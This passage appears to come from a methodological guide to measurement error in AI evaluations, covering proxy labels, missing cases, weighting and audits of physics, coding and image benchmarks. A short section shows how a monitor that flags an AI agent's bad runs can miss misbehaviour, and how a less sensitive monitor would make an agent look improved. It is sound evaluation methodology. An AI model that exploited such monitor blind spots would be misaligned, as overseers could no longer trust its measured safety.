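An evaluator can test for proxy bias by measuring the wanted quantity directly on a small part of the data.

1. Write down what Y is, and list the comparisons the evaluation will make, for example between systems, patient groups or people with and without AI help.
2. Draw a random subsample from each group or system, including cases that the cheap label counts as failures. If several systems attempted the same tasks, use the same tasks for all of them.
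3. Measure Y on the subsample as carefully as possible, without showing the assessors the cheap label or which system produced the output. Have a second assessor repeat some of the measurements, and keep a category for cases without a clear answer.
4. Calculate G = L − Y for each case, then average it separately for every group and every system.
5. If the averages differ by enough to affect the decision, change the label, and test the new one in the same way.

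Suppose two coding agents attempt the same 100 randomly chosen tasks, and maintainers review everything they produce.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 70 | 65 |
| Acceptable to maintainers | 35 | 45 |
| Gap | 35 points | 20 points |

The tests put agent A ahead by 5 points, and the maintainers put agent B ahead by 10. The difference in gaps is 15 points. If every acceptable solution also passed the tests, and the two agents' gaps are unrelated, the standard error of this difference is

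√[(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 100] = 0.062,

or about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 tasks the standard error would be about 12 points, and the same difference could easily be a coincidence. A small subsample that shows no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the gap is constant. The evaluator should report the range of differences that the data allow.

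Even when a yes/no label makes errors at the same rates everywhere, the gap usually varies, because it depends on the true share of successes. In the earlier example of two groups receiving a benefit, this variation roughly halved the difference between the groups but left their order intact. An evaluator who only needs a ranking can keep such a label, provided its false positive and false negative rates are each the same across the groups being ranked and together add up to less than 100%.

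Dell and Rambachan observe that researchers in the past often had to accept whatever proxy existed. With AI, an evaluator can test several candidate labels on the same subsample and keep the label whose gap varies least across the comparisons that matter. Choosing the label with the highest overall accuracy could repeat the problem with health costs.

Sometimes nobody can measure Y even on a subsample, as with crimes that go unreported. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 real felony arrests and simulated future offences under a range of assumptions about how crime differs between neighbourhoods. They then checked which version of the algorithm did better under each assumption. An AI evaluator can similarly work out how much more the label would have to overstate one agent's performance than another's to reverse the result. If agent A leads agent B by 5 points, the result would reverse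 if the label overstated A's score by over 5 points more than B's. METR's figures for tested code suggest that differences of that size are plausible.

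## Finding the cases that never receive a label

A random subsample can expose bad labels only among cases that someone can draw and measure. Many cases fall outside that group, and leaving them out can cause coverage error. Even careful rechecking of the existing labels will not reveal this error, because it comes from cases that have no label.

### Where cases drop out

Survey researchers lose cases at several points. In the UK earnings study by Bollinger and colleagues, 65% of employees agreed to let the researchers link their answers to tax records. Linking succeeded for 71% of those who agreed, so the researchers could compare the two sources for only about 46% of employees. Austria avoided refusals by not asking for consent.

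Other people take part at first and then stop. In Danish data that linked a survey panel to official earnings records for 1994 to 2001, people who later left the panel had reported their earnings less accurately than those who stayed. An analyst who kept only people with complete histories would have overestimated the survey's accuracy.

Some people have no record to find. Jackman and Spahn (2021), in *Politically Invisible in America*, matched a random sample of the US population to voter files and marketing lists. At least 11% of adult citizens were on none of the lists, and another 12% no longer lived at their listed address. Two in five Black and Hispanic citizens were unreachable in one of these ways, compared with 18% of white citizens. Unreachable citizens were also poorer and less engaged in politics.

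Losses like these can distort a total even when every remaining label is right. Pew Research Center looked for members of its survey panel in five commercial voter files. Among the members found in each file, recorded turnout in 2016 was 71% to 78% in four files and 86% in the fifth, which contained the fewest members. Only about 60% of eligible Americans had voted. Panel members were more politically engaged than the public to begin with, and engaged people are also easier to match, so a file that misses more people tends to miss more nonvoters. Keeping only the 42% of members who appeared in all five files raised turnout to 87% or 88% in four of them.

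AI evaluations lose cases in similar ways. Users decline to share their conversations, experts do not return their ratings, and evaluators cannot find out how a piece of advice turned out. The evaluations also lose any task whose answer no grader can check.

### Large surveys with large errors

A very large number of labels does not make up for missing cases. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

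| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Whom the survey could invite | Active Facebook users | Households with a known mobile number or email address | Members of a panel recruited by post |
| Error by mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

A random sample of 250,000 usually has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the largest survey looked extremely precise, but its estimate was 17 points too high. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

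Official counts can be wrong too, since states reported some vaccinations late. But even if the true count was 10% higher than reported, uptake would rise by less than ten points, and both large surveys would still be too high. It is harder to say how much of the error came from missing people, because Bradley and colleagues measured the total error. That total would include error from any respondents who falsely claimed a vaccination, much as some nonvoters claim to have voted. The surveys also worded their questions differently.

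The two large surveys were also unreliable for measuring change over time. Their errors grew between January and May, so both exaggerated how fast vaccine uptake was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if people's willingness to answer never changed. Early in 2021 vaccination depended largely on eligibility, but later it depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to willingness to answer a survey. An AI developer who collects user ratings in the same way every month could see a false trend for a similar reason.

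### The error formula

Bradley and colleagues use a formula that shows how a small difference in who responds can ruin a large sample. Let Y be the outcome for each of the N people in the population. Let R be 1 for the n people whose answers the survey records and 0 for everyone else. The sampled fraction is f = n/N.

The covariance of Y and R across the population is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. People without a recorded answer add nothing to the product, so its average is f times the mean of the recorded answers. The product of the averages is f times the mean for the whole population. Therefore

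cov(Y, R) = f × [mean(recorded) − mean(population)].

A covariance also equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √[f(1 − f)], and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Putting the two expressions together and dividing by f gives

mean(recorded) − mean(population) = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

Suppose that 250,000 people answer out of 250 million, half of the population is vaccinated, and the correlation between being vaccinated and answering is 0.005. Then f is 0.001, σ is 0.5, and the error is

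0.005 × √(0.999/0.001) × 0.5 = 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. The standard error of a random sample of m people is σ/√m, which reaches 0.079 when m is 40. The 250,000 answers are therefore about as informative as 40 answers from people chosen at random. For the real Delphi-Facebook survey in April 2021, Bradley and colleagues put the equivalent random sample at fewer than 10 people.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that about 1.16 of every 1,000 vaccinated people answer, compared with 0.84 of every 1,000 unvaccinated people. Nobody could detect that difference from the answers alone. Under random selection, the correlation would typically be about 1/√N, or 0.00006, about 80 times smaller.

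Collecting more answers shrinks the middle term of the formula, because f grows, but this reduces the error only if ρ stays the same. Recruiting twice as many people through the same channel doubles both response rates and raises ρ, so the error is still 8 points. The usual margin of error falls from 0.20 to 0.14 points, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer with a million user ratings from a billion conversations. The sampled fraction is again 0.001, and if satisfied users are slightly more likely to leave a rating, the developer could overstate satisfaction by 8 points. A small sample doesn't by itself prevent such errors. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the official figure.

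### Tasks chosen because they can be scored

For a benchmark, the population might be all the tasks that people want an AI system to do. Y is then whether the system succeeds at a task, and R is whether the task is in the benchmark. If the benchmark accepts only closed answers, such as a number or one of four options, R is 0 for every task that calls for an essay, a design or a research plan.

Y and R are probably positively correlated. Developers can use the same automatic check to score a benchmark and to train a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass. The tasks that are easiest to label are therefore also the easiest to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that AI progress has clearly accelerated on several measures, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

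To widen the range of tasks behind its time horizons, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the best models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. People have to label such tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult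 to establish.

Data from inside AI companies show how much the choice of tasks can affect a score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. The agents would score 79% on a test made up only of training-run checks and 52% on a test with equal numbers of both tasks, and each score would be accurate for the population of tasks it covers.

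Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its employees' tasks. Coverage error probably explains only part of that ratio. The benchmark figure was converted from a general index of AI capabilities, which introduces other errors, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. The direction of the gap is more convincing than its size, because OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks.

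Benchmarks can also leave out human results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only. If two people finish a task in two hours each and a third gives up after five, the recorded length is two hours. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the models had completed were longer than the records implied. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the missing attempts affected the level far more than the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

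### Keyword searches and alarms

Evaluators often have far more logs of AI behaviour than they can read, and some search for keywords to decide which ones to open. Logs without any of the keywords then have no chance of being labelled, as with the refusals that Dubois and colleagues' search missed. Weighting cannot correct for this, because it uses labelled cases to represent similar unlabelled ones, and every labelled log contains a keyword. A keyword search is still a good way to find examples showing that a behaviour occurs, but it cannot establish how often the behaviour occurs.

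Alarms create a similar problem, known as selective labelling, in which a decision determines which cases get a label. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Similarly, a company that investigates an AI agent's actions only when a monitor raises an alarm learns how many alarms were justified, but not how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. If the company made the monitor less sensitive, it would confirm fewer incidents, and the agent would appear to have improved.

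The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases the monitor didn't flag. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 runs and the monitor flags 1,000 of them.

| | Runs | Runs checked | Bad runs found | Estimated bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| No alarm | 99,000 | 2,000, at random | 4 | 198 |

The second row lets the company estimate that the monitor catches 300 of about 498 bad runs, or 60%. Without it, the company would know only that 30% of the alarms were justified. The estimate is rough because it depends on four cases. The usual 95% range for such a small count puts the number of missed bad runs between 54 and 507, which means the monitor catches between 37% and 85% of all bad runs. Even if reviewers had found no bad runs among the 2,000, as many as 150 could remain in the other 97,000. Studying very rare behaviour through random checks takes a lot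 of reviewing, so planted cases are a useful supplement.

### Drawing up the list of cases

An evaluator should write down a sampling frame, the list from which to draw cases, before finding out which ones are easy to label. For a coding assistant, this list might contain every request from one month, including those that no test can score. The evaluator can then count how many cases each later step removes, and why. That count should include questions that auditors throw out.

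The sampling frame may be incomplete. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey drew from an excellent list of addresses, but the Bureau had a mobile number or email address for only about 81% of the households on it. Similarly, a month of requests to a coding assistant leaves out people who had already given up on it and tasks nobody thought to try.

Combining more lists finds more of the missing cases, but those still missing can differ from those found. In Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, each of five files contained between 4% and 50% of the panel members who were certain they were not registered to vote, and the five together contained two thirds. Among all unregistered members, including those unsure of their status, 52% of the people in none of the files were Hispanic, compared with 21% of the people in at least one.

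Next, the evaluator should give every case in the frame a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal. In the monitoring example, every run with an alarm had a 100% chance and every other run about 2%, and the estimate was weighted to account for the difference. Dell and Rambachan explain that without a random validation sample, the credibility of the results depends on assumptions about how AI models behave across settings. Random selection also loses much of its value if many of the selected cases never get a label. If experts rate only the 60 easiest of 100 randomly chosen proposals, the chance of receiving a label is unknown again. It is usually better to select fewer cases and follow up on missing ratings.

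### Weighting and its limits

When some groups respond less than others, analysts can give more weight to the members of those groups who did respond. In the Household Pulse wave from late March 2021, only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. About 39% of these respondents reported a vaccination, compared with 67% of those with postgraduate degrees. Weighting by education alone would lower the estimated vaccination rate from about 52% to 47%.

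The Census Bureau weighted the survey by education, race, age and sex, yet its vaccination estimate was more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting works only if people who respond resemble those in the same group who do not. Vaccinated high-school graduates may have been more willing to answer than unvaccinated ones, or easier to reach.

Bradley and colleagues also tested whether the small survey was accurate because of better weighting. They weighted a March Axios-Ipsos wave by only age and gender, to roughly imitate the Delphi-Facebook method. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high in the same period. So most of the advantage came from how Ipsos recruited its panel, which included giving tablets and internet access to people who had neither. Similarly, weighting benchmark tasks to match the mix of programming languages or subjects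 in real use will not help if the scorable tasks within each language or subject are easier than the rest.

### Bounds for cases that nobody can label

If some cases still can't be labeled, the evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose that a grader can settle 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, and that an assistant succeeded at 480 of those. The reported success rate would normally be 80%. If the assistant failed at all of the other 400, the true rate is 48%, and if it succeeded at all of them, it is 88%. This range is always as wide as the share of cases without a label, here 40 percentage points, so it is of little use when most labels are missing.

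An extra assumption can narrow the range. If the assistant does no better on the unsettled requests than on the settled ones, its success rate is at most 80%. The evidence from METR and OpenAI makes this assumption plausible, but the evaluator should state it so that readers can reject it.

Collecting more labels where they are missing is more convincing. Suppose experts review a random 100 of the 400 unsettled requests and find 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 they cannot decide. Scaled up to all 400, that is 160 successes, 160 failures and 80 undecided. The overall success rate is then between 64% and 72%, apart from sampling error of a few points, so the review has narrowed the range from 40 points to 8.

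Bounds cover only the cases in the frame. In Pew Research Center's panel, 65% of members had a record of voting in 2016 in at least one file, and another 12% said they had voted but had no record. If none of the other members voted, turnout in the panel was between 65% and 77%, depending on how many of those 12% had voted. Turnout among all eligible Americans was about 60%, below that range, because the panel had attracted people who were more likely to vote.

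## Auditing an existing set of reference labels

Many evaluators download a benchmark with answers and a grader that other people made, sometimes years earlier, and have to decide whether to believe the scores. They can audit the benchmark by rechecking individual cases and tracing each wrong verdict to its cause.

### Six physics benchmarks

Physicists report that language models are very capable in practice, yet they score poorly on physics benchmarks. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues investigated this mismatch by auditing six benchmarks of text questions with definite final answers. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level physics).

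Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. They classified each error they found as a benchmark error (a faulty question or reference label), a grader error or a model error.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
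| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, 148 of the 152 audited failures were not caused by model errors. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth rests on top. If each ball weighs P, the reference label is √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 turns this into the reference label, but the grader gave it a score of zero because it scores answers by their edit distance from the reference expression.

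Some reference labels were plainly impossible. An HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, but the label was −√2. The correct value is 2 − √2, and the label's author made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight without giving a distance or a speed.

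The model did make real mistakes. When asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, it correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves.

### Where the higher scores came from

Ansari and colleagues dropped the faulty questions from four of the benchmarks and repaired most of those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. They then ran the models again, with a model judge grading throughout. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's results before and after. The last column is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

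| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Accepted answers per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

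On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of accepted answers increased several-fold, mostly because the new grader recognised correct answers that the old one had rejected. On HLE-Physics, the number of accepted answers fell slightly, and the score rose by 31 points only because the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. Removing a question that has no correct label is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on which questions the auditors remove. If they had repaired those 86 instead, the score on all 202 could have been anywhere from 45% to 88%.

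Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after cover different questions, and that the repairs involved expert judgement. They add that the model often solved a question correctly despite a wrong label, so the excluded questions are not simply ones it cannot do. For CritPt, they had suitable experts for only 56 of the 70 questions. The official answers are not public, so a single reviewer worked out each reference answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs, so most of the gap came from differences in how answers were judged. A separate Anthropic audit that corrected 31 CritPt questions lends some support, with a later model, Fable 5.1, scoring 88.4% on the corrected version.

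Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether the model, the benchmark or the grader was at fault. Physics PhD students reviewed the four benchmarks other than CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and two of them independently classified 196 of the 250 failures. They disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of these, one student blamed the benchmark and the other the grader, so neither blamed the model. The other 22 disputes were about whether the model was at fault, which is a lot compared with the 12 errors finally attributed to it. The students had also seen a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have steered them towards the same answer. The evidence that the old graders were broken is therefore very strong, but the exact number of model errors is less certain.

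### Auditing only the failures

A more serious weakness is that the students reviewed only the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, out of 502 it attempted in separate runs. Faulty questions among the 252 it passed stayed in the benchmarks. There may be many of these, since experts who checked every question in CMT-Benchmark found faults in 60% of them.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 200 are ambiguous. A model passes 100 of the ambiguous items and 600 of the other 800.

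| Items removed | Passed | Remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,000 | 70.0% |
| The 100 ambiguous items that failed | 700 | 900 | 77.8% |
| All 200 ambiguous items | 600 | 800 | 75.0% |

Removing only the failed ambiguous items leaves 100 ambiguous items that the model passed, which pulls its score above the 75% it achieves on sound items. An audit that removes only failed items can never lower a score. If the model had instead passed 180 of the ambiguous items and 520 of the sound ones, its initial score would still have been 70%. Removing only the failed ambiguous items would raise that to 71.4%, but removing all the ambiguous items would lower it to 65%.

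Removing questions that a particular model failed also makes comparisons between models less reliable. On UGPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6 Sol by 86.5% to 83.0% before the audit but trailed it by 90.9% to 92.1% afterwards. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 18 removed questions in the audit run. Between the two evaluations, the number of accepted answers per attempt fell by 12 for Gemini and by 7.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The change of grader may explain part of that difference, but an audit based on Gemini's failures might have favoured Gemini.

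Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one, which also makes mistakes. In discrepant analysis, they use a third test to recheck only the samples on which the two disagree. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* includes such a comparison for another bacterium, in which 55 of 58 results agreed. After the researchers retested specimens to resolve the disagreements, the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected samples it detects) rose from 91% to 100%, and its specificity (the share of uninfected samples it identifies as negative) rose from 96% to 100%.

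Discrepant analysis rechecks a sample only when the two tests disagree, so it misses the mistakes they share. It can therefore make the new test look better but never worse. An audit of failures works the same way, since a failure is a case where the output and the label disagree. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* covers common inappropriate methods and gives discrepant analysis special attention. *Multicenter Evaluation of the BIOFIRE Blood Culture Identification 2 Panel* takes a better approach. It investigated disagreements and reported the findings, but did not recalculate the test's performance.

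Like an audit, a repair can be one-sided, for example if it adds correct labels without removing wrong ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) rescored image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that an earlier model could not classify. People had since relabelled many of the pictures. When Guo accepted both the old and new labels, the best model's accuracy rose 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, it rose 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. This stricter scoring covers slightly fewer pictures, because some contain none of the permitted objects. It gave the model credit for 26% of its former errors and removed credit for 13% of its former successes, which had matched labels for objects that were not there.

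### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

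In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one task, a program must read type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that was not in the description. One such task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

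The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the other 362 tasks received no such review. The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks, because the engineers examined only tasks that were unusually likely to be faulty.

Some passes were also suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it got the parameter from the software's release notes, so its code passed partly because of what was in its training data.

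Wrong reference labels can expose the same problem, because a model is unlikely to agree with them unless it has learned them or shares the labeller's habits. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined preference benchmarks, which ask which of several answers is best. One model agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel suspected were wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. They regard this as a reason to inspect the model's training data, not as proof that the model had seen the benchmark.

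SWE-Bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, had similar faults. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of its 731 tasks for review. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. An audit that relies on agents may therefore miss this fault in particular. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

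An auditor can look for false passes by giving a grader deliberately wrong results, rather than waiting for a model to produce them. Xiao and Cai did this in their November 2026 audit of nine policy benchmarks. One task in WorkArena++, a benchmark of office work, requires a gap of at most one hour between scheduled requests, but its grader accepted a two-hour gap because the code set the limit at 24 hours. In another benchmark, an agent must record several users' passwords, and the grader accepted a file that repeated one user's record and left out the others.

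Rerunning the benchmark's own software is a weaker check. When Xiao and Cai reran a program that calculates reference labels for bankruptcy cases, it reproduced the published values, including the inconsistent ones.

### Using models' answers to find suspects

Random checks find rare errors slowly, so auditors can save time by starting with the items that are most likely to be wrong.

Land and Bikel looked for suspects with item response theory, a method from mental testing that estimates people's ability and the properties of test questions together. They gave 20,986 items from seven benchmarks to 114 models. In their version, the probability that a model's answer matches an item's label is

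P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is close to c for a very weak model and close to d for a very strong one. On a sound item, d should be near 1. If the label is wrong, d will be near 0 because strong models will tend to give a different answer.

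Suppose an item has four options, with c = 0.25, a = 2 and b = 0. A weak model, with θ = −2, matches the label about 25% of the time whether d is 1 or 0. A strong model, with θ = 2, matches it 99% of the time if d is 1 and less than 1% of the time if d is 0. Nearly all the evidence about d therefore comes from the strong models' answers. Land and Bikel fitted every item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if d = 0 fit the answers better.

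This method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Leaving subjective items aside, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the label, reached 91.5%, so an auditor can do nearly as well without the statistical software. The number of models matters more than the choice of method. Among the 100 most suspicious items, the share mislabelled fell from 98% with 114 models to 71% with seven.

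These percentages are probably less reliable than they look. No expert rechecked all the items. GPT-5.4 judged which labels were wrong after reading strong models' arguments for and against each one, so a mistake that strong models share could lead to both a flag and its confirmation. Strong models can also agree on a plausible wrong answer that weaker models choose only by chance. Land and Bikel think this may be why six of the 165 items analysed from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were flagged. They therefore use a flag as a reason to review an item, never to change its label automatically.

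A failure screen is an even simpler filter that keeps only the items every model gets wrong. Guo tested such screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, which people have relabelled twice. All 66 classifiers in the main group got the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. This strict screen saves reviewers time, but it misses most of the errors, because these pictures contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. A looser screen, which keeps every picture that one ordinary classifier gets wrong, catches roughly three fifths of the wrong labels. It keeps a quarter of the pictures, of which 28% are mislabelled.

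Benchmark authors often use the same screens to make a benchmark harder, which also collects wrong labels. According to the new human labels, 32% of the pictures that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label. Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that require current models to fail, which may help explain why so many of its physics questions were faulty. Careful selection afterwards can prevent the problem. ImageNet-A also collects pictures that classifiers got wrong, but people picked out the clear ones, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

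Disagreement among models is a much less reliable sign of a wrong label in some fields. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most of the models disagreed with the label. An automated checker with search access examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 labels as wrong (23.8%), dismissed 653 flags as false alarms (65.4%) and left 107 undecided. Replacing each flagged label with the majority answer would have spoiled more than two correct labels for every one it repaired.

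The difference from Land and Bikel's 81% has several possible causes. Berriche and colleagues used far fewer models and gave weak ones the same vote as strong ones. Cybersecurity questions often concern obscure facts, which many models may get wrong together. The two studies also confirmed errors differently, and a checker that searches for sources may be stricter than one that weighs models' arguments. Both percentages describe only the flagged items, so neither is the error rate of a benchmark.

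Some labeling faults can be found without running a model. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether an agent broke a policy. Xiao and Cai searched the benchmark for identical questions with different labels and found 60 groups of them in one test set. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question must disagree with at least 61 of these labels. The conflicting labels show that something is wrong, but not which label to change. The agent's record may be missing a detail that once distinguished the cases.

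### An audit protocol

The following procedure estimates how often labels and graders are wrong, and also searches for as many errors as possible.

1. Save the original questions, labels, grader and outputs. Write down what will count as each kind of error before looking at any cases.
2. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the failures. To compare several systems, draw items at random instead, without regard to who passed them, and review every system's output on each.
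3. Add suspects: items that strong models reject, identical questions with different labels, and labels that are impossible on their face. Test the grader with deliberately wrong outputs, and with correct ones in an unusual form.
4. Have reviewers work out an answer from the question before they see the label. Then show them the label and the output, but not the grader's verdict, the system's name or any AI-written analysis. OpenAI's engineers formed their own view of each SWE-Bench Pro task before reading the automated analysis.
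5. Give each case to a second reviewer and settle disagreements as an expert panel would, keeping a category for questions that have no single answer.
6. Report separate error rates for questions, labels, graders and models, and report each for passes and failures.
7. Repair what can be repaired. Xiao and Cai point out that saved outputs can be rescored after a change to a label or grader, but a change to the question requires new outputs.
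8. Publish the score with and without the repairs, and the number of items behind each. Date the repaired labels, since some will go out of date.

The categories in step 6 apply to passes as well as failures.

| Fault | If the output failed | If the output passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model was wrong | The model was right |
| Grader | A correct answer was rejected | A wrong answer was accepted |
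| Reference label | A correct answer differed from a wrong label | The output repeated the label's mistake |
| Question | No verdict is justified | No verdict is justified |

Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 items, and reviewers check 100 random passes and 100 random failures.

| Reviewers' verdict | Passes checked | Scaled to 700 | Failures checked | Scaled to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90 | 630 | 30 | 90 |
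| Wrong answer | 6 | 42 | 50 | 150 |
| Question has no single answer | 4 | 28 | 20 | 60 |

The original score is 70%. The model answered an estimated 720 of the 912 items with a usable question correctly, so the repaired score is 78.9%, plus or minus about four points. If auditors had checked only the failures, they would have credited the model with 790 correct answers out of 940 items, or 84.0%. The few errors among the passes matter because each checked pass represents seven items, compared with three for each checked failure.

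Suspect items need separate weights, as the flagged runs did in the earlier monitoring example. If reviewers check all 50 suspect items, each counts once, and the random samples represent only the other 950 items.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine the two kinds of checking more efficiently. Their method divides the labels into groups, predicts the errors in each group from the checks so far, and samples more heavily from large groups where the outcome is uncertain. Every unchecked label keeps a known chance of selection and the method weights the results accordingly, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The auditor can also stop at any point without invalidating the margin of error.

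Lin and colleagues tested the method on 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. Estimating the error rate to within two percentage points typically took 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that also lets the auditor stop at any time. A conventional confidence interval would have needed 1,481 checks, and it relies on an approximation.

The Kenyan data also show why an overall error rate is not enough. Landowners can earn credits based on a measure of biodiversity, which fell from 8.16 to 4.94 after experts corrected the submitted labels. Recording a cow as a lion adds a rare species and raises the measure considerably, while confusing two common and similar species hardly changes it. Lin and colleagues therefore direct more checks to labels whose correction could change the result. Similarly, when two AI systems give the same answer to a question,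 correcting its label changes both scores equally, so reviewers who care only about the difference between the scores should spend most of their time on questions where the answers differ.

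## Correcting cheap labels with a small random validation sample

A random audit shows how often labels are wrong, and the same sample can also be used to correct a result calculated from those labels. Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 transcripts of an AI system's conversations and flags 30% of them for misbehaviour. Experts then label 400 randomly chosen transcripts from this set without seeing the judge's verdicts.

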